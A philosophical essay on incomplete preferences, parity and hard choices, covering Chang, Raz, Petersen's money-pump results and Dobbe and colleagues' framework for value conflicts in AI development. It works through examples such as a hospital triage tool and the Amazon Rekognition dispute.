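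A drawback of this rule is that her past affects what she may do now. Suppose two clarinettists with the same options and preferences are both offered L, but one gave up L+ yesterday and the other never had it. The rule forbids only the first to accept. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* objects that L+ is gone whatever she does, so refusing L on that account commits the sunk-cost fallacy, like finishing a worthless canal because half of it is already paid for.

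The paper also shows how hard it is to avoid the problem. Let C+ be a slightly improved musical career. If ending up with a known loss is less rational, then someone who has given up L+ should choose C over L, while someone who has given up C+ should choose L over C. But L and C compare in the same way in both cases, so the comparison can't explain both requirements. We have to reject one of three principles:

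- It is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will end in an avoidable loss.
- One series of choices can be less rational than another only if some of the choices in it are.
- In choices where only the value of the options matters, only the options still available count.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* rejects the principle about avoidable losses. On this view, a person can make a series of trades that loses her money she could have kept, and be no less rational for it. The paper compares her to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people each make the choice that is better for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It treats a person's choices on different days much like the choices of different people.

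But Monday's chooser and Tuesday's chooser are more closely connected than most pairs of players, because they have the same preferences and Tuesday's remembers what Monday's gave up. This is also less clearly a sunk-cost fallacy than the canal case, because the builder makes herself worse off by finishing the canal, whereas the clarinettist doesn't prefer L to C. According to the paper, she may use her past to break such a deadlock but doesn't have to, and that permission is enough for anyone who just wants to know how to avoid the loss.

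### Planning ahead

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) combines memory with planning. Under a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent starts with the plans that are acceptable at the moment of choice and drops any that was previously worse than another of them. In the pump with four offers, our chooser would not take C− at the end, because C was better and she could have had it. She can therefore refuse C at the third offer without risk, since she will keep L+. She refuses the $99,000 and $100,000 jobs because the plan of refusing everything gets her L+, which is better than both. She ends up with L+ or C, and no outcome she could have reached is better than either.

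Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never ends up with an outcome that is worse than another she could have planned for, as long as her preferences are not circular like the professor's. Similar results hold when she is uncertain about what will happen. If she works backwards from the end, these results hold even when the probability of an event depends on what she plans to do after it.

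Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument fails if rationality requires people to keep to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it, but he objects that rationality doesn't seem to require this. Suppose she planned to keep L+ and has now reached the fourth offer. The plan ruled out C− because C was better, but C is no longer available and she doesn't prefer L+ to C−, so she seems free to take C−. Still, even if nothing obliges her to stick to the plan, she can do so without acting against a preference, unlike the professor with circular preferences, who could keep to a plan only by turning down a contract he preferred. If she does, Gustafsson can criticise her only by using the rule of caution, which applies even when she is certain to stick to the plan.

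Another worry is that planning removes the gaps in an agent's preferences. Petersen became interested in the question through a proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down. The proposal relies on such gaps. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that once an agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, since someone who chooses C from L, L+ and C may choose L+ the next time she gets the same offer. This is a good answer about her preferences but a weaker one about her behavior, because anyone who knows her plan can predict her actions until she has carried it out.

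Planning also depends on knowing what choices are coming. If she meets options she had never thought of, her earlier choices can narrow what she will accept, so that she acts more and more like someone with complete preferences. Petersen shows that this process has a limit, which depends on how many options she can't rank against one another.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

Gaps cause a different problem when people don't know which prize they are choosing. Hare (2010) raised this puzzle in *Take the sugar*, and Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents it with two closed boxes, one larger than the other. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which box gets a voucher for a skiing holiday and which gets one for a beach holiday, then added a dollar to the larger box.

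| Coin | Larger box | Regular box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Skiing and $1 | Beach |
| Tails | Beach and $1 | Skiing |

Suppose you have no preference between two holidays, and adding a dollar to one of them wouldn't change that. A coin toss decides which holiday goes in which of two boxes, and a dollar is then added to one box. If you don't know how the coin landed, does rationality require you to take the box with the extra dollar?

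If you go by your chances, you must prefer the larger box. Each box gives you an even chance of skiing or the beach, but the larger one adds a dollar either way. A principle called Stochastic Dominance requires you to prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of prizes you like better.

If you go by what is actually in the boxes, there are two cases to compare. After heads, the larger box holds skiing and a dollar, which you don't prefer to the beach. After tails, it holds the beach and a dollar, which you don't prefer to skiing. So you know that the regular box won't give you a prize you like less than the one in the larger box. According to a principle called Statewise Maximality, you then don't have to prefer the larger box.

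Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should take the dollar. On the information you have, the dollar is the only difference between the gambles. This is a reply to the objection that you would have no preference if you could see inside both boxes, so it seems strange that you must have one now. Repeating the game also favours the larger box. If you play twice and the coin lands heads once and tails once, choosing the larger box both times gets you both holidays and $2, while always choosing the regular box gets you only the holidays. Always taking the regular box is therefore a poor policy, though someone who plays only once can reply that she isn't adopting a policy.

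Whoever takes the dollar has to accept that reason can require you to prefer one gamble to another even when you're certain that you won't prefer its prize to the other's. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a related conflict in which preferences with gaps over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both the standard independence axiom and a principle called Negative Dominance. Many people find both principles plausible. Independence requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't change your preference. Negative Dominance says, roughly, that you shouldn't prefer one gamble to another if you don't prefer any of its prizes to any of the other's.

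### Choosing, picking and committing

These rules only exclude taking the $100,000 job when the $101,000 one is available, so someone who follows them all still doesn't know whether to take L+ or C. According to Joseph Raz, reasons often do no more than make several options eligible, and the will then chooses among them. A music lover who takes C can cite the beauty of the music, and she doesn't need a further reason why C is better than the legal career.

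Chang thinks this leaves the choice unexplained. In Raz's example, a pear and a banana are supposed to be incomparable as desserts, and you want the pear. Raz held that your wanting it doesn't count when you compare the two, but can make it rational to choose the pear once the comparison has failed. Chang replies that if your desire was relevant from the start, Raz counts it twice, and you could just as well count the banana's potassium twice. If it wasn't, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a different one.

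Chang also distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary selection, picking and "plumping". A rational person can pick between equally good options, such as two identical tins of soup, but Chang thinks a person can only plump for one of two incomparable options, which is not an exercise of reason. Since people seem to choose careers rationally, she infers that the careers are comparable. Raz would deny that reason has failed in such cases, because he thinks it only has to establish that both careers are worth choosing.

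If L and C are on a par, Chang offers a third possibility, based on a distinction between two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside the will, such as the beauty of clarinet music or the size of a legal salary. Will-based reasons come from a person's act of committing to something. If our chooser commits herself to the beauty of music, that beauty becomes a will-based reason for C as well as a given one, and she may then have most reason to choose C. Someone else in her position could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer.

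Chang allows will-based reasons to settle a choice only when the given reasons are on a par, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. People don't have to commit to an option, either. A person may drift into law because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents, without committing to it. Chang thinks drifting is also rational, since it doesn't go against any given reason. But she also says it would be irrational to toss a coin between two careers that are on a par, and it isn't clear why drifting along with your parents' wishes should be any better.

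Unlike a promise or a binding plan, a commitment in Chang's sense doesn't need anyone else's acceptance and can be withdrawn a moment later, so it gives no protection against the money pump. Our chooser could commit to music when she gives up L+ for C, and to financial security when she gives up C for L the next day. She might have had most reason to make each swap and still end up $1,000 a year worse off. Petersen's rule would stop her from ending up with L, but it gives no guidance on whether to choose C in the first place, which is the question Chang's account is meant to answer.

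### Can people create reasons at will?

A reason normally helps people recognize when they are making a mistake. If our chooser can create a reason to be a musician by willing it, and cancel it a minute later, it is hard to see what mistake it could ever help her recognize. Gustafsson similarly argues that merely having decided on a plan in the past gives someone no reason to stick to it.

Chang would answer that a commitment is more than a bare decision. She argues that we can't explain commitments in terms of beliefs, desires or intentions, because to commit is to will something to be a reason. Willing this presupposes that we can succeed, just as stipulating what a word means presupposes that stipulation can give it that meaning. Since committing presupposes that people can create reasons themselves, she finds it implausible that the reasons they gain by committing come from a principle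 independent of the will. So if commitments change our reasons, the will must be the source of the new ones.

The conclusion depends on that "if". Presupposing that something works doesn't show that it does, since people who cast spells presuppose that spells work. Stipulating a word's meaning succeeds because speakers can then use the word that way, and Chang needs a comparable account of how willing something to be a reason can succeed. She cites evidence that people's brains work differently when they follow external reasons than when they choose by an internal state. But even if there are two ways of choosing, it doesn't follow that one of them creates reasons.

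Chang's criticism of Raz also raises a difficulty for her own view. The beauty of the music was already one of the given reasons that left the two careers on a par, and it counts again after the commitment. She answers that one fact can provide two reasons if those reasons have different sources. But that answer works only if the will is a source of reasons, which is the point in dispute.

It is also unclear why she should commit to music rather than money. The given reasons don't favour either commitment, so choosing between them looks like mere picking. Chang accepts that people in the same position can commit differently, and thinks this is how they make themselves into different people. She argues that if all reasons were given, being rational would mean only discovering them and doing what they require. This makes will-based reasons attractive, but people may be less free than they would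 like.

A commitment can also create ordinary reasons through its effects. After ten years of practice, with friends in the orchestra and no law degree, C may be the better career for her. That would explain why a choice that was once hard can later seem obvious, without appealing to reasons that come from the will alone. But these reasons don't help her on Friday, when neither career has such a history. If she rejects Chang's account, she can still choose C for the beauty of the music, a good reason that nothing outweighs. But she can't say that she had more reason to choose C than to become a lawyer.

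## Is comparability a foundation for choice or a diagnostic?

Comparability can be used as a foundation, meaning a truth about value that justifies choices, or as a diagnostic, meaning a test for finding and sorting value conflicts. Someone who uses it as a foundation, for example to justify her choice of career, needs to know whether parity exists and whether people can create reasons by committing. She can leave much of that open if she only wants to know which of her choices need more than a calculation. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz have used comparability in both ways.

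### What each use has to prove

Comparability is a foundation for choice only if the options stand in some positive relation and that relation is what justifies choosing one of them. Chang defends the second claim, which she calls comparativism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it holds whatever moral theory the chooser accepts.

Not everyone thinks choices need this foundation. Raz requires only that no alternative be better, and "satisficers" think people may sometimes choose what is good enough even when something better is available. For example, a hospital that accepts any software meeting a safety standard has to compare products with the standard, but not with each other. Comparativism also gives developers less guidance than they might hope for, because it permits either of two designs that are on a par.

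Using comparability as a diagnostic requires weaker assumptions than using it as a foundation for choice. A test for hard choices could be useful even if every pair of options had a hidden ranking, because it would mark the cases where nobody should trust a confident ranking. To be useful, though, the conflicts it flags should mostly need different handling from the ones it doesn't flag.

### A lens and a foundation in the same paragraph

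In 2019, Dobbe and colleagues endorsed intuitive comparability "as a lens" and not as a superior philosophical position, so they were using it as a diagnostic. But in the next sentence they wrote that the idea "provides a foundation for normative reasoning between possible value regimes". By "foundation" they may have meant only a starting point for discussion, since in their appendix they called the idea a "stepping stone" to a fuller account.

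Even so, part of their proposal needs comparability to be more than a diagnostic. They write that when communities clash, developers must specify new criteria, and they equate these criteria with Chang's will-based reasons. But in her theory, such reasons can settle a choice only in cases of parity. If a clash has some other cause, the new criteria may still be sensible, but Chang's theory doesn't support them.

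They also describe AI safety as safeguarding comparability for everyone a system affects, but they go on to describe people's power to take part in designing, training and deploying the system. That power is worth protecting whether or not people's values are comparable, so safety in this sense doesn't depend on a disputed claim about value, as their wording suggests it does.

By 2021, Dobbe and colleagues were calling for a "principled diagnostic approach" that would help developers anticipate hard choices and resolve them with feedback from the people affected. They define hard choices as situations of parity, so diagnosing a hard choice already attributes the difficulty to parity. But their definition of parity covers any values that matter to a similar degree and that nobody can rank by measuring them directly. Two options with a hidden ranking could meet that definition, whereas for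 Chang, options on a par have no such ranking to find. The looser definition suits a diagnostic because it covers more of the conflicts that developers should notice, but it drops the claim that no ranking exists, which a foundation in parity would need.

### Two versions of a triage tool

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two versions of a triage tool, software that identifies emergency patients who need a doctor at once. Version A catches 92 of every 100 urgent cases but gives no explanation. Version B catches 88 and prints its reasons, which nurses can check. Both cost the same and wrongly flag the same number of patients. The 2021 paper describes a recurring dilemma of this kind, in which a more complex model performs better but a simpler one makes it easier to hold someone accountable.

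The department's director thinks neither version is the better triage tool. To test whether they are equally good, she imagines A+, which catches 92.5 of every 100 urgent cases and is otherwise the same as A. In a hospital with 2,000 urgent cases a year, A+ would catch ten more than A, so it is clearly better than A. If she still doesn't think A+ is better than B, then by her own judgements A and B are not equally good, and she faces a hard choice.

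Her judgements make sense if she has a range of exchange rates in mind. Suppose she thinks that B's printed reasons are worth between two and six extra cases caught per 100, and that no figure in this range is more correct than the others. B is then worth 90 at the low end, where both A and A+ beat it, and 94 at the high end, where it beats both. To beat B across the whole range, a version without reasons would have to catch more than 94 cases per 100.

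*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) extends Rabinowicz's model, in which one option is better than another only if every permissible ranking places it higher. In the extended model, an option comes closer to being better as the share of rankings that favour it grows. If every figure from two to six counts equally, A beats B on half of the range and A+ beats B on five eighths of it. A+ is therefore closer than A to being better than B, but still not better. Believers in hard zones can use this to explain the gradation that Broome attributed to vagueness.

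The test is more informative when the improvement doesn't settle the choice than when it does. Suppose version A had caught 93.8 cases per 100 from the start. The choice would still have been hard, but catching another half a case per 100 would have raised A above 94, making it better than B. The director might then have wrongly concluded that the original versions were equally good.

### False alarms

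The test gives a false alarm when it flags a choice that isn't hard. This can happen when the chooser doesn't regard the improvement as an improvement. If the hospital measured A's catch rate on 1,000 urgent cases, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a measured rise from 92% to 92.5% could easily be chance. A director who ignores it may be indifferent between A and B. In *Hard Choices*, Chang advises making the improvement bigger until it is definitely an improvement. This prevents some false alarms, but a bigger improvement is also more likely to settle a choice that was hard.

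The improvement must also count towards the covering consideration. If the company that sells A offers the director a free holiday, she may like the offer more, but A is no better as a triage tool.

Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, found evidence that false alarms are common. They asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study, neither of which they thought better than the other, and then offered a 5% discount on one. Among those choosing between drinks, 38% said the discounted option was still neither better nor worse than the other, as did 37% of those choosing between events and 51% of those choosing between courses.

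Reuter and Messerli also asked whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. Of the people whose choices had seemed hard, 15 out of 21 said no for drinks, 11 out of 14 for events and 12 out of 29 for courses. If they meant it, the discount didn't make the option better for them, so the original options could still have been equally good even though the discount didn't settle the choice.

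However, when Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people only this last question, between 85% and 91% said the discounted option was better. Perhaps people who have just decided that a discount doesn't matter in one comparison go on ignoring it in the next. The director should therefore decide whether A+ is better than A before she compares either with B.

Ignorance can cause a false alarm even if she does everything in the right order. Suppose nobody has measured how often nurses who read B's reasons notice an urgent case that the software missed. If a trial showed that they catch five such patients per 100 with B and none with A, then B and the nurses together would catch 93. B would then beat both A and A+ on urgent cases caught and still provide reasons, so the choice would no longer seem hard.

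*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* mentions another proposal for identifying incomplete preferences, which counts two options as incomparable for a person who will pay a small price to postpone the decision. But the director might pay to keep the old system for another month either because she can't rank the options or because she is waiting for the results of a trial.

### Misses

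The test can also miss a hard choice, most easily when someone imposes a scale too early. Suppose the hospital's purchasing office gives each version one point per case caught and adds w points for printed reasons. A then scores 92, A+ scores 92.5 and B scores 88 + w. A beats B if w is less than 4, and B beats A if w is more than 4. If w is exactly 4, A and B tie, and A+ beats them both. Whatever single figure the office chooses for w, the test will miss the hard choice, even though the director still hesitates between two and six.

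A questionnaire that forces people to choose can have the same effect. For this reason, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the preference data used to align AI systems. It adds that a fully rational person who is forced to choose may look only "bounded-rational", as if limited by time or ability.

The director could easily look like this. If she has to choose on a form, she may pick A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday. She also prefers A+ to A, so her recorded preferences form a cycle. She had no ranking of A and B to report, but an analyst who saw only the record might conclude that she was confused.

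Letting people answer "neither" would help, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that they would then have to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and from indifference, which is hard to expect of everyone who takes a survey.

### Where neutrality ends

The small-improvement test can detect a hard choice without identifying its cause, just as finding a fever doesn't tell a doctor whether antibiotics will help. Espinoza makes a version of this point in *The small improvement argument*, arguing that the reasoning behind the test fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague words like "better than".

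We can't identify the cause from the director's range of exchange rates either. The range could represent the preferences that are permissible for her, or the different ways of making "better triage tool" precise. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that someone who believes in vagueness could interpret their model the second way. They choose the first interpretation mainly because they already accept a theory on which being better means being what people ought to prefer.

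People can therefore agree that the choice is hard while disagreeing about why. But each explanation suggests a different next step.

| Possible cause | Step it suggests | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of a ranking | Investigate | Run a trial to see how many missed patients nurses rescue with B's reasons |
| Vagueness | Stipulate | Decide that reasons are worth three cases per 100, and choose A |
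| Incomparability | Refuse or pick | Buy neither version, or pick one without claiming that it compares well with the other |
| Parity | Commit | Stand for explaining its decisions to patients, and choose B |

The wrong step can harm patients. If the hospital commits to B's reasons when a cheap trial would have shown that nurses never use them, it misses urgent cases without gaining anything in return. If it keeps running trials when there is no ranking to find, patients wait for a tool that could already be helping them.

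Refusing may also be a mistake. Dobbe and colleagues say that not building a system should remain an option when people continue to dissent, and in 2021 they associated refusal with the view that values are incomparable. But buying neither version is also an option that the hospital has to compare with the others. If nurses working alone catch 80 of every 100 urgent cases and explain their decisions as well as B does, B is better than having no tool, so the difficulty of comparing A with B is not a reason to reject both.

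Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, proposed an experimental way to tell whether a comparison is hard because of incomparability or because of parity or rough equality. They considered a choice between careers in law and art, where extra holidays might tip someone towards law. If the careers are incomparable, they reasoned, anyone whom the holidays persuade is really choosing the holidays, so people who value holidays more should need fewer of them to choose law. If the careers are on a par or roughly equal, there should be little or no such pattern. They concluded that parity or rough equality fits their results better than incomparability.

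But believers in parity should expect the pattern too. If the director came to value each caught case twice as much, B's reasons would be worth between one and three cases instead of between two and six. A version without reasons would then have to catch only 91 cases per 100, not 94, to match B at the top of the range. She would need a smaller improvement because she valued each caught case more, even if A and B were on a par. The pattern's absence would therefore be as hard to explain under parity as under incomparability.

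People's willingness to toss a coin doesn't reveal the cause either. Chang thinks it would be irrational to toss a coin between careers that are on a par, but Reuter and Messerli found people as willing to toss one in hard cases as between equally good options. The stakes may matter more than the cause. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* suggests that someone torn between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can just pick one, while an arbitrary pick seems wrong for Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and going to war. Similarly, a hospital may owe its patients a better explanation than a coin toss, whether the two versions are on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ranked.

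Investigation is usually a sensible first step, because the director can recognise a useful trial without settling any philosophical dispute. If the choice is still hard afterwards, she might choose B under any of the remaining explanations, but how she could honestly defend it depends on which one is right. If "better" is vague, she can say that the hospital had to draw a line somewhere. If the versions are on a par, she can say that it has committed itself to giving reasons. The second defence requires her to accept a disputed theory of value, for which the test gives no evidence.

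### From one person to a committee

Now suppose a committee makes the choice, and each member has a definite exchange rate. The consultant thinks B's reasons are worth two cases per 100, the patients' representative thinks five, and the senior nurse thinks six. The consultant therefore prefers A to B, while the other two prefer B to both A and A+.

If the committee calls one version better only when everyone agrees, then neither A nor B is better. All three members prefer A+ to A, but they don't all prefer A+ to B. The committee's verdicts match the undecided director's, so by the small-improvement test, the choice counts as hard. But this result comes from disagreement among the members, none of whom finds the choice hard.

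If the committee decides by majority vote instead, B beats both A and A+ by two votes to one. The apparent hard choice disappears, although the members' preferences and the software haven't changed. With three or more options, majority voting can cause a different problem, Condorcet's paradox, in which most voters prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, even though each voter has a consistent ranking.

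Hájek and Rabinowicz compare a person who is torn between options to a jury whose members rank them differently. This explains why the director and the committee look alike. But the model includes only permissible rankings, and some members of a real committee may have rankings that aren't permissible. The consultant might own shares in the company that sells A, or the nurse might value printed reasons mainly because they protect staff from blame. If only one member's ranking is defensible, the committee needs to discover the others' mistakes rather than treat A and B as on a par.

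People can also all find a choice hard without disagreeing about anything, like the imagined ethics experts in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* who are all completely certain that no single set of weights is correct. To tell the two situations apart, the hospital could ask each committee member for a private judgement before the meeting, and allow "neither" as an answer.

People who disagree may need to argue, compromise, vote or give someone the authority to decide. Chang's account of commitment doesn't replace any of these, because she describes commitments as "solo activities of the will". If the nurse commits to explaining decisions to patients, that doesn't give the consultant a will-based reason. The hospital could announce a policy of explaining its decisions, but this would be closer to a promise than to a commitment in Chang's sense. The committee is also deciding for patients, who will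 bear the risk of a missed case and may have made no such commitment.

Dobbe and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that Chang developed parity for a single agent and that they are reinterpreting it for many stakeholders. They say this makes weighing options political, because stakeholders differ in their interests and power. This change does little harm if comparability is used as a diagnostic, since developers should notice disagreement as well as parity. It matters much more if comparability is meant to be a foundation for choice, because Chang's arguments are about how two options compare. They give no reason to think that two designs are on a par just because two communities want different ones.

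Clashes between communities also don't reveal every hard choice. The 2021 paper recommends ways for people to dissent, partly to reveal parity. Dissent would quickly show that the consultant and the nurse want different versions. But if every committee member were as undecided as the director, a purchasing office that had set w at 3 could buy version A without anyone objecting.

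## How has the idea been used to organise value conflicts in AI development?

Developers who wait for someone to object will miss some hard choices and discover others only when the system is finished. The 2021 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* therefore describes where in a project to look for these choices and whom to ask. Dobbe and colleagues divide development into four activities: deciding what a system is for, choosing what it will represent, tuning and testing it, and putting it to use. The activities form a cycle, so developers may return to any earlier decision if someone objects to the finished system.

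Each activity has its own dilemma and leads to a commitment, which for Dobbe and colleagues means a pledge to stakeholders about how the developers intend the system to operate. Stakeholders are all the people the system involves or affects. Dobbe and colleagues take their emphasis on dissent from Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks dissent is how people in a democracy find out that a law needs changing.

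### Four stages and their dilemmas

Suppose the hospital decides to build its own triage tool instead of buying one. It first has to write what Dobbe and colleagues call a sociotechnical specification, which sets out whom the tool should serve, who will run it and how anyone will know whether it works. Writing it poses a dilemma between inclusion and resolution. If the hospital consults only its emergency doctors, it may finish within a week but overlook patients who speak too little English to describe their symptoms. If it also consults every patients' group, trade union and ambulance crew, it may never agree on what to build.

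Dobbe and colleagues want developers to hear from opponents of a project as well as supporters, including people it affects only indirectly. Developers should then commit to a set of requirements and a division of responsibilities. They should settle in advance any question that would otherwise stop the system from working, and leave the rest for stakeholders to decide later. This is sensible advice, but whoever decides which questions can wait has considerable power over the result.

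The next stage is featurization, the choice of what information the model will use and how. Developers can leave out something that matters, include something inappropriate, or represent something badly. If the hospital leaves out home addresses, the tool can't learn that people from remote villages tend to arrive sicker. Including them may lead the tool to treat patients from poor districts as less urgent because those patients received less care in the past. Developers should ask the people whom the model describes. They commit to respecting those people's self-determination, which may mean giving up information that would make predictions more accurate.

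In 2019, the dilemma at this stage was between model-based and model-free methods, which roughly means building in expert knowledge or letting a system learn from any signals that predict success. The new version is more widely useful, because developers of any model have to decide what to leave out. But the hospital could test the tool with and without addresses. If one version of the tool served every group of patients better, there would be no dilemma.

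During optimization, developers choose criteria for a good result, adjust the model to meet them and test whether the system is safe to use. The dilemma at this stage is between verification and validation, which Dobbe and colleagues (2021) define confusingly. Engineers usually say that verification means checking whether they built the system right, according to its specification, while validation means checking whether they built the right system, one that does what people need. Dobbe and colleagues swap these slogans and count meeting users' needs as part of verification. Their definitions are otherwise close to the usual ones, in which verification tests a system against its specification and validation tests how it performs in the real world. A hospital that followed the swapped slogans might ask nurses whether its AI tool helps them and call this verification, while its engineers used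 the same word for checking the software against a written specification.

The underlying contrast is still useful because good results on old patient records don't guarantee good results on a crowded Saturday night, especially for groups who rarely appear in the records. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to ask stakeholders about their specific concerns, commit to a way of checking for them and revise it as new problems appear. But the hospital should both verify and validate its tool, and the two compete mainly for time and money. In 2019, Dobbe and colleagues themselves described the decision as how to divide a team's scarce resources. Deciding how many weeks to spend on each kind of test may be difficult, as many ordinary budgeting decisions are.

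The last stage, integration, concerns what people can do once a system is in use, particularly if it fails. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the terms "exit" and "voice" from the social theorist Albert Hirschman. People have exit if they can stop using a system without suffering for it, and voice if they can propose changes that someone will seriously consider. At this stage developers should listen especially to groups nobody had thought of as users, and should commit to public accountability. A patient who arrives unconscious has no exit, so the hospital should at least let patients and their families challenge how it uses the tool.

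Dobbe and colleagues say that administrators must keep both exit and voice possible, so these are not rival options either. They can still conflict indirectly. If the patients most likely to complain can easily go to another hospital, those who stay may lose their best advocates. A hospital that noticed this would have a reason to strengthen its complaints procedure, but it would not face a hard choice between exit and voice.

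The framework also changes what it means to resolve a hard choice. According to the 2021 glossary, hard choices require deliberation "in order to make the options technically commensurable". Developers need something they can write into software, such as a rule that printed reasons are worth three extra urgent cases caught per 100. But committing to an option in Chang's sense doesn't create a unit of measurement, and agreeing on a figure is closer to what a believer in vagueness would recommend. Because the glossary equates comparability with similarity, a developer who followed it could also overlook a hard choice between two very different options, which is the kind that interests Chang most.

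### Three views of vagueness and three kinds of feedback

Dobbe and colleagues also sort earlier work on AI and values by the view of vagueness they think underlies it. They argue that each view comes with a standard for handling values and a preferred kind of feedback.

| View of vagueness | Standard | Preferred feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: there is a sharp answer, though perhaps nobody knows it | Metanormativism: rules for acting when unsure which moral view is right | Preference learning |
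| Ontic incomparabilism: no objective basis favours one answer | Value pluralism: no single scheme can order all human values | Refusal |
| Semantic indeterminism: the answer depends on how a community uses words | Fuzziness: the lines between ways of talking are blurred | Equitable outcomes |

In preference learning, a system infers what people want from what they do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. This approach suits someone who believes that a complete but hidden ranking exists and can be discovered. But if version A of the triage tool is better than version B and nobody can tell, watching the hospital's director choose won't reveal it. People who reject hidden rankings can also use preference learning, as long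 as their method allows for gaps in people's preferences.

The pairing of incomparability with refusal is weaker still. Luke Stark, whom Dobbe and colleagues cite as an example, compares facial recognition to plutonium and thinks hardly anyone should use it. He seems to have compared its harms with its benefits and found the harms much greater, which he could not do if they were incomparable. Value pluralism doesn't imply incomparability either, as Ross's theory of duties shows. The label "ontic incomparabilism" also conflates vagueness in the world with incomparability, two things that Broome's distinction between soft and hard zones separates.

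Semantic indeterminism fits best with research on algorithmic fairness, where people mean different things by "fair" and developers have to choose one precise definition before they can measure fairness. Dobbe and colleagues explain the view by imagining that Persians, Romans and Greeks each have a different rule for what counts as a heap. But a word can also be vague within a single community, and people who agree on what "fair" means may still disagree about how much fairness is worth. In addition, equitable outcomes are a goal, whereas learning preferences and refusing a system are ways of getting or giving feedback.

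Dobbe and colleagues also changed how they classified one example, Mark Zuckerberg's speculation that a mathematical law might govern whom and what people care about. They used it to illustrate semantic indeterminism in 2019 and epistemicism in 2021. The second choice makes more sense, but the change suggests that the categories are loose. They are more useful as a reminder that each kind of feedback leaves something out. Observing behaviour may invade people's privacy, refusing a system doesn't determine what to build instead, and measuring bias doesn't settle which measure to use.

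### Amazon, the ACLU and a confidence threshold

The 2019 paper tried out an earlier, three-stage version of the framework on a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's software for comparing faces. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, described a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) built a database of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for the face of every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with someone who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress.

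By these percentages, about 11 of the 28 were people of colour, so the software wrongly matched roughly 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the others. With so few cases, chance could explain some of the difference, but if errors were equally likely for everyone, people of colour would make up this large a share of the wrong matches in only about one in 70 such tests.

Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and reports those above a threshold, 80% by default. On the day the ACLU published its results, an Amazon spokesperson said the company advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). The next day Matt Wood, who managed Amazon's machine-learning services, recommended 99%. The ACLU (2018) pointed out in reply that in 2017 Amazon and an Oregon county had published instructions for searching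 arrest photos at a threshold of 85%.

Amazon also repeated the test at 99% with 850,000 faces and found no false matches, GeekWire reported. This is consistent with the ACLU's result, since a higher threshold should produce fewer false matches. But a higher threshold can also miss true matches, and a test that counts only false matches can't show how many. To choose between 95% and 99%, a police force would need to know how many suspects it would miss at each threshold, and decide how many of those misses it would have to avoid to justify stopping one innocent person. Amazon added that officers use the software mainly to narrow a search and then make their own judgement, which may prevent some mistakes. But Snow worried that a false match could bias an officer before an encounter began.

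Dobbe and colleagues argued that Amazon and the ACLU meant different things by "safe". Amazon had settled the software's design with the private customers who would use it, so it saw the ACLU's settings as misuse. The ACLU was concerned with everyone whose face the police might search for, and correcting a mistake after an arrest would be too late for them. Dobbe and colleagues then looked for a decision at each stage. When designing the software, Amazon could have built in limits on its use, or let it pick up any signal that made it more accurate. During training, Amazon provided an adjustable threshold with written advice, but Dobbe and colleagues thought some thresholds looked arbitrary and doubted that they reflected any agreement among the people affected. At deployment, regulators could have treated Rekognition as a private product that needs a certificate, or as a public service whose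 users have legal protections.

Dobbe and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the ACLU used the arrest photos to train Rekognition. According to Snow, the ACLU only searched them, so Amazon alone determined how the software compared faces. They were still right to ask what was in the database, because the mix of faces in it could affect whom the software wrongly matched.

The case is a good example of people talking past each other, but it isn't clearly a hard choice. A police chief might face a hard choice between thresholds of 95% and 99%. The ACLU, however, was asking Congress to suspend police use of the technology altogether, not asking for a better threshold, and Amazon wanted to keep selling it. The two sides disagreed, but neither was torn, because each thought its own option was clearly better.

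Many people had objected before the test. In June 2018, the ACLU and its partners delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures, and groups of investors and employees wrote to Amazon's chief executive. Amazon didn't stop selling the technology to police until June 2020, at first for one year. It announced the decision days after IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition, as Fortune (2020) reported, and during the protests that followed George Floyd's death. This supports Dobbe and colleagues' view that feedback channels aren't enough unless someone has the power to make a company respond.

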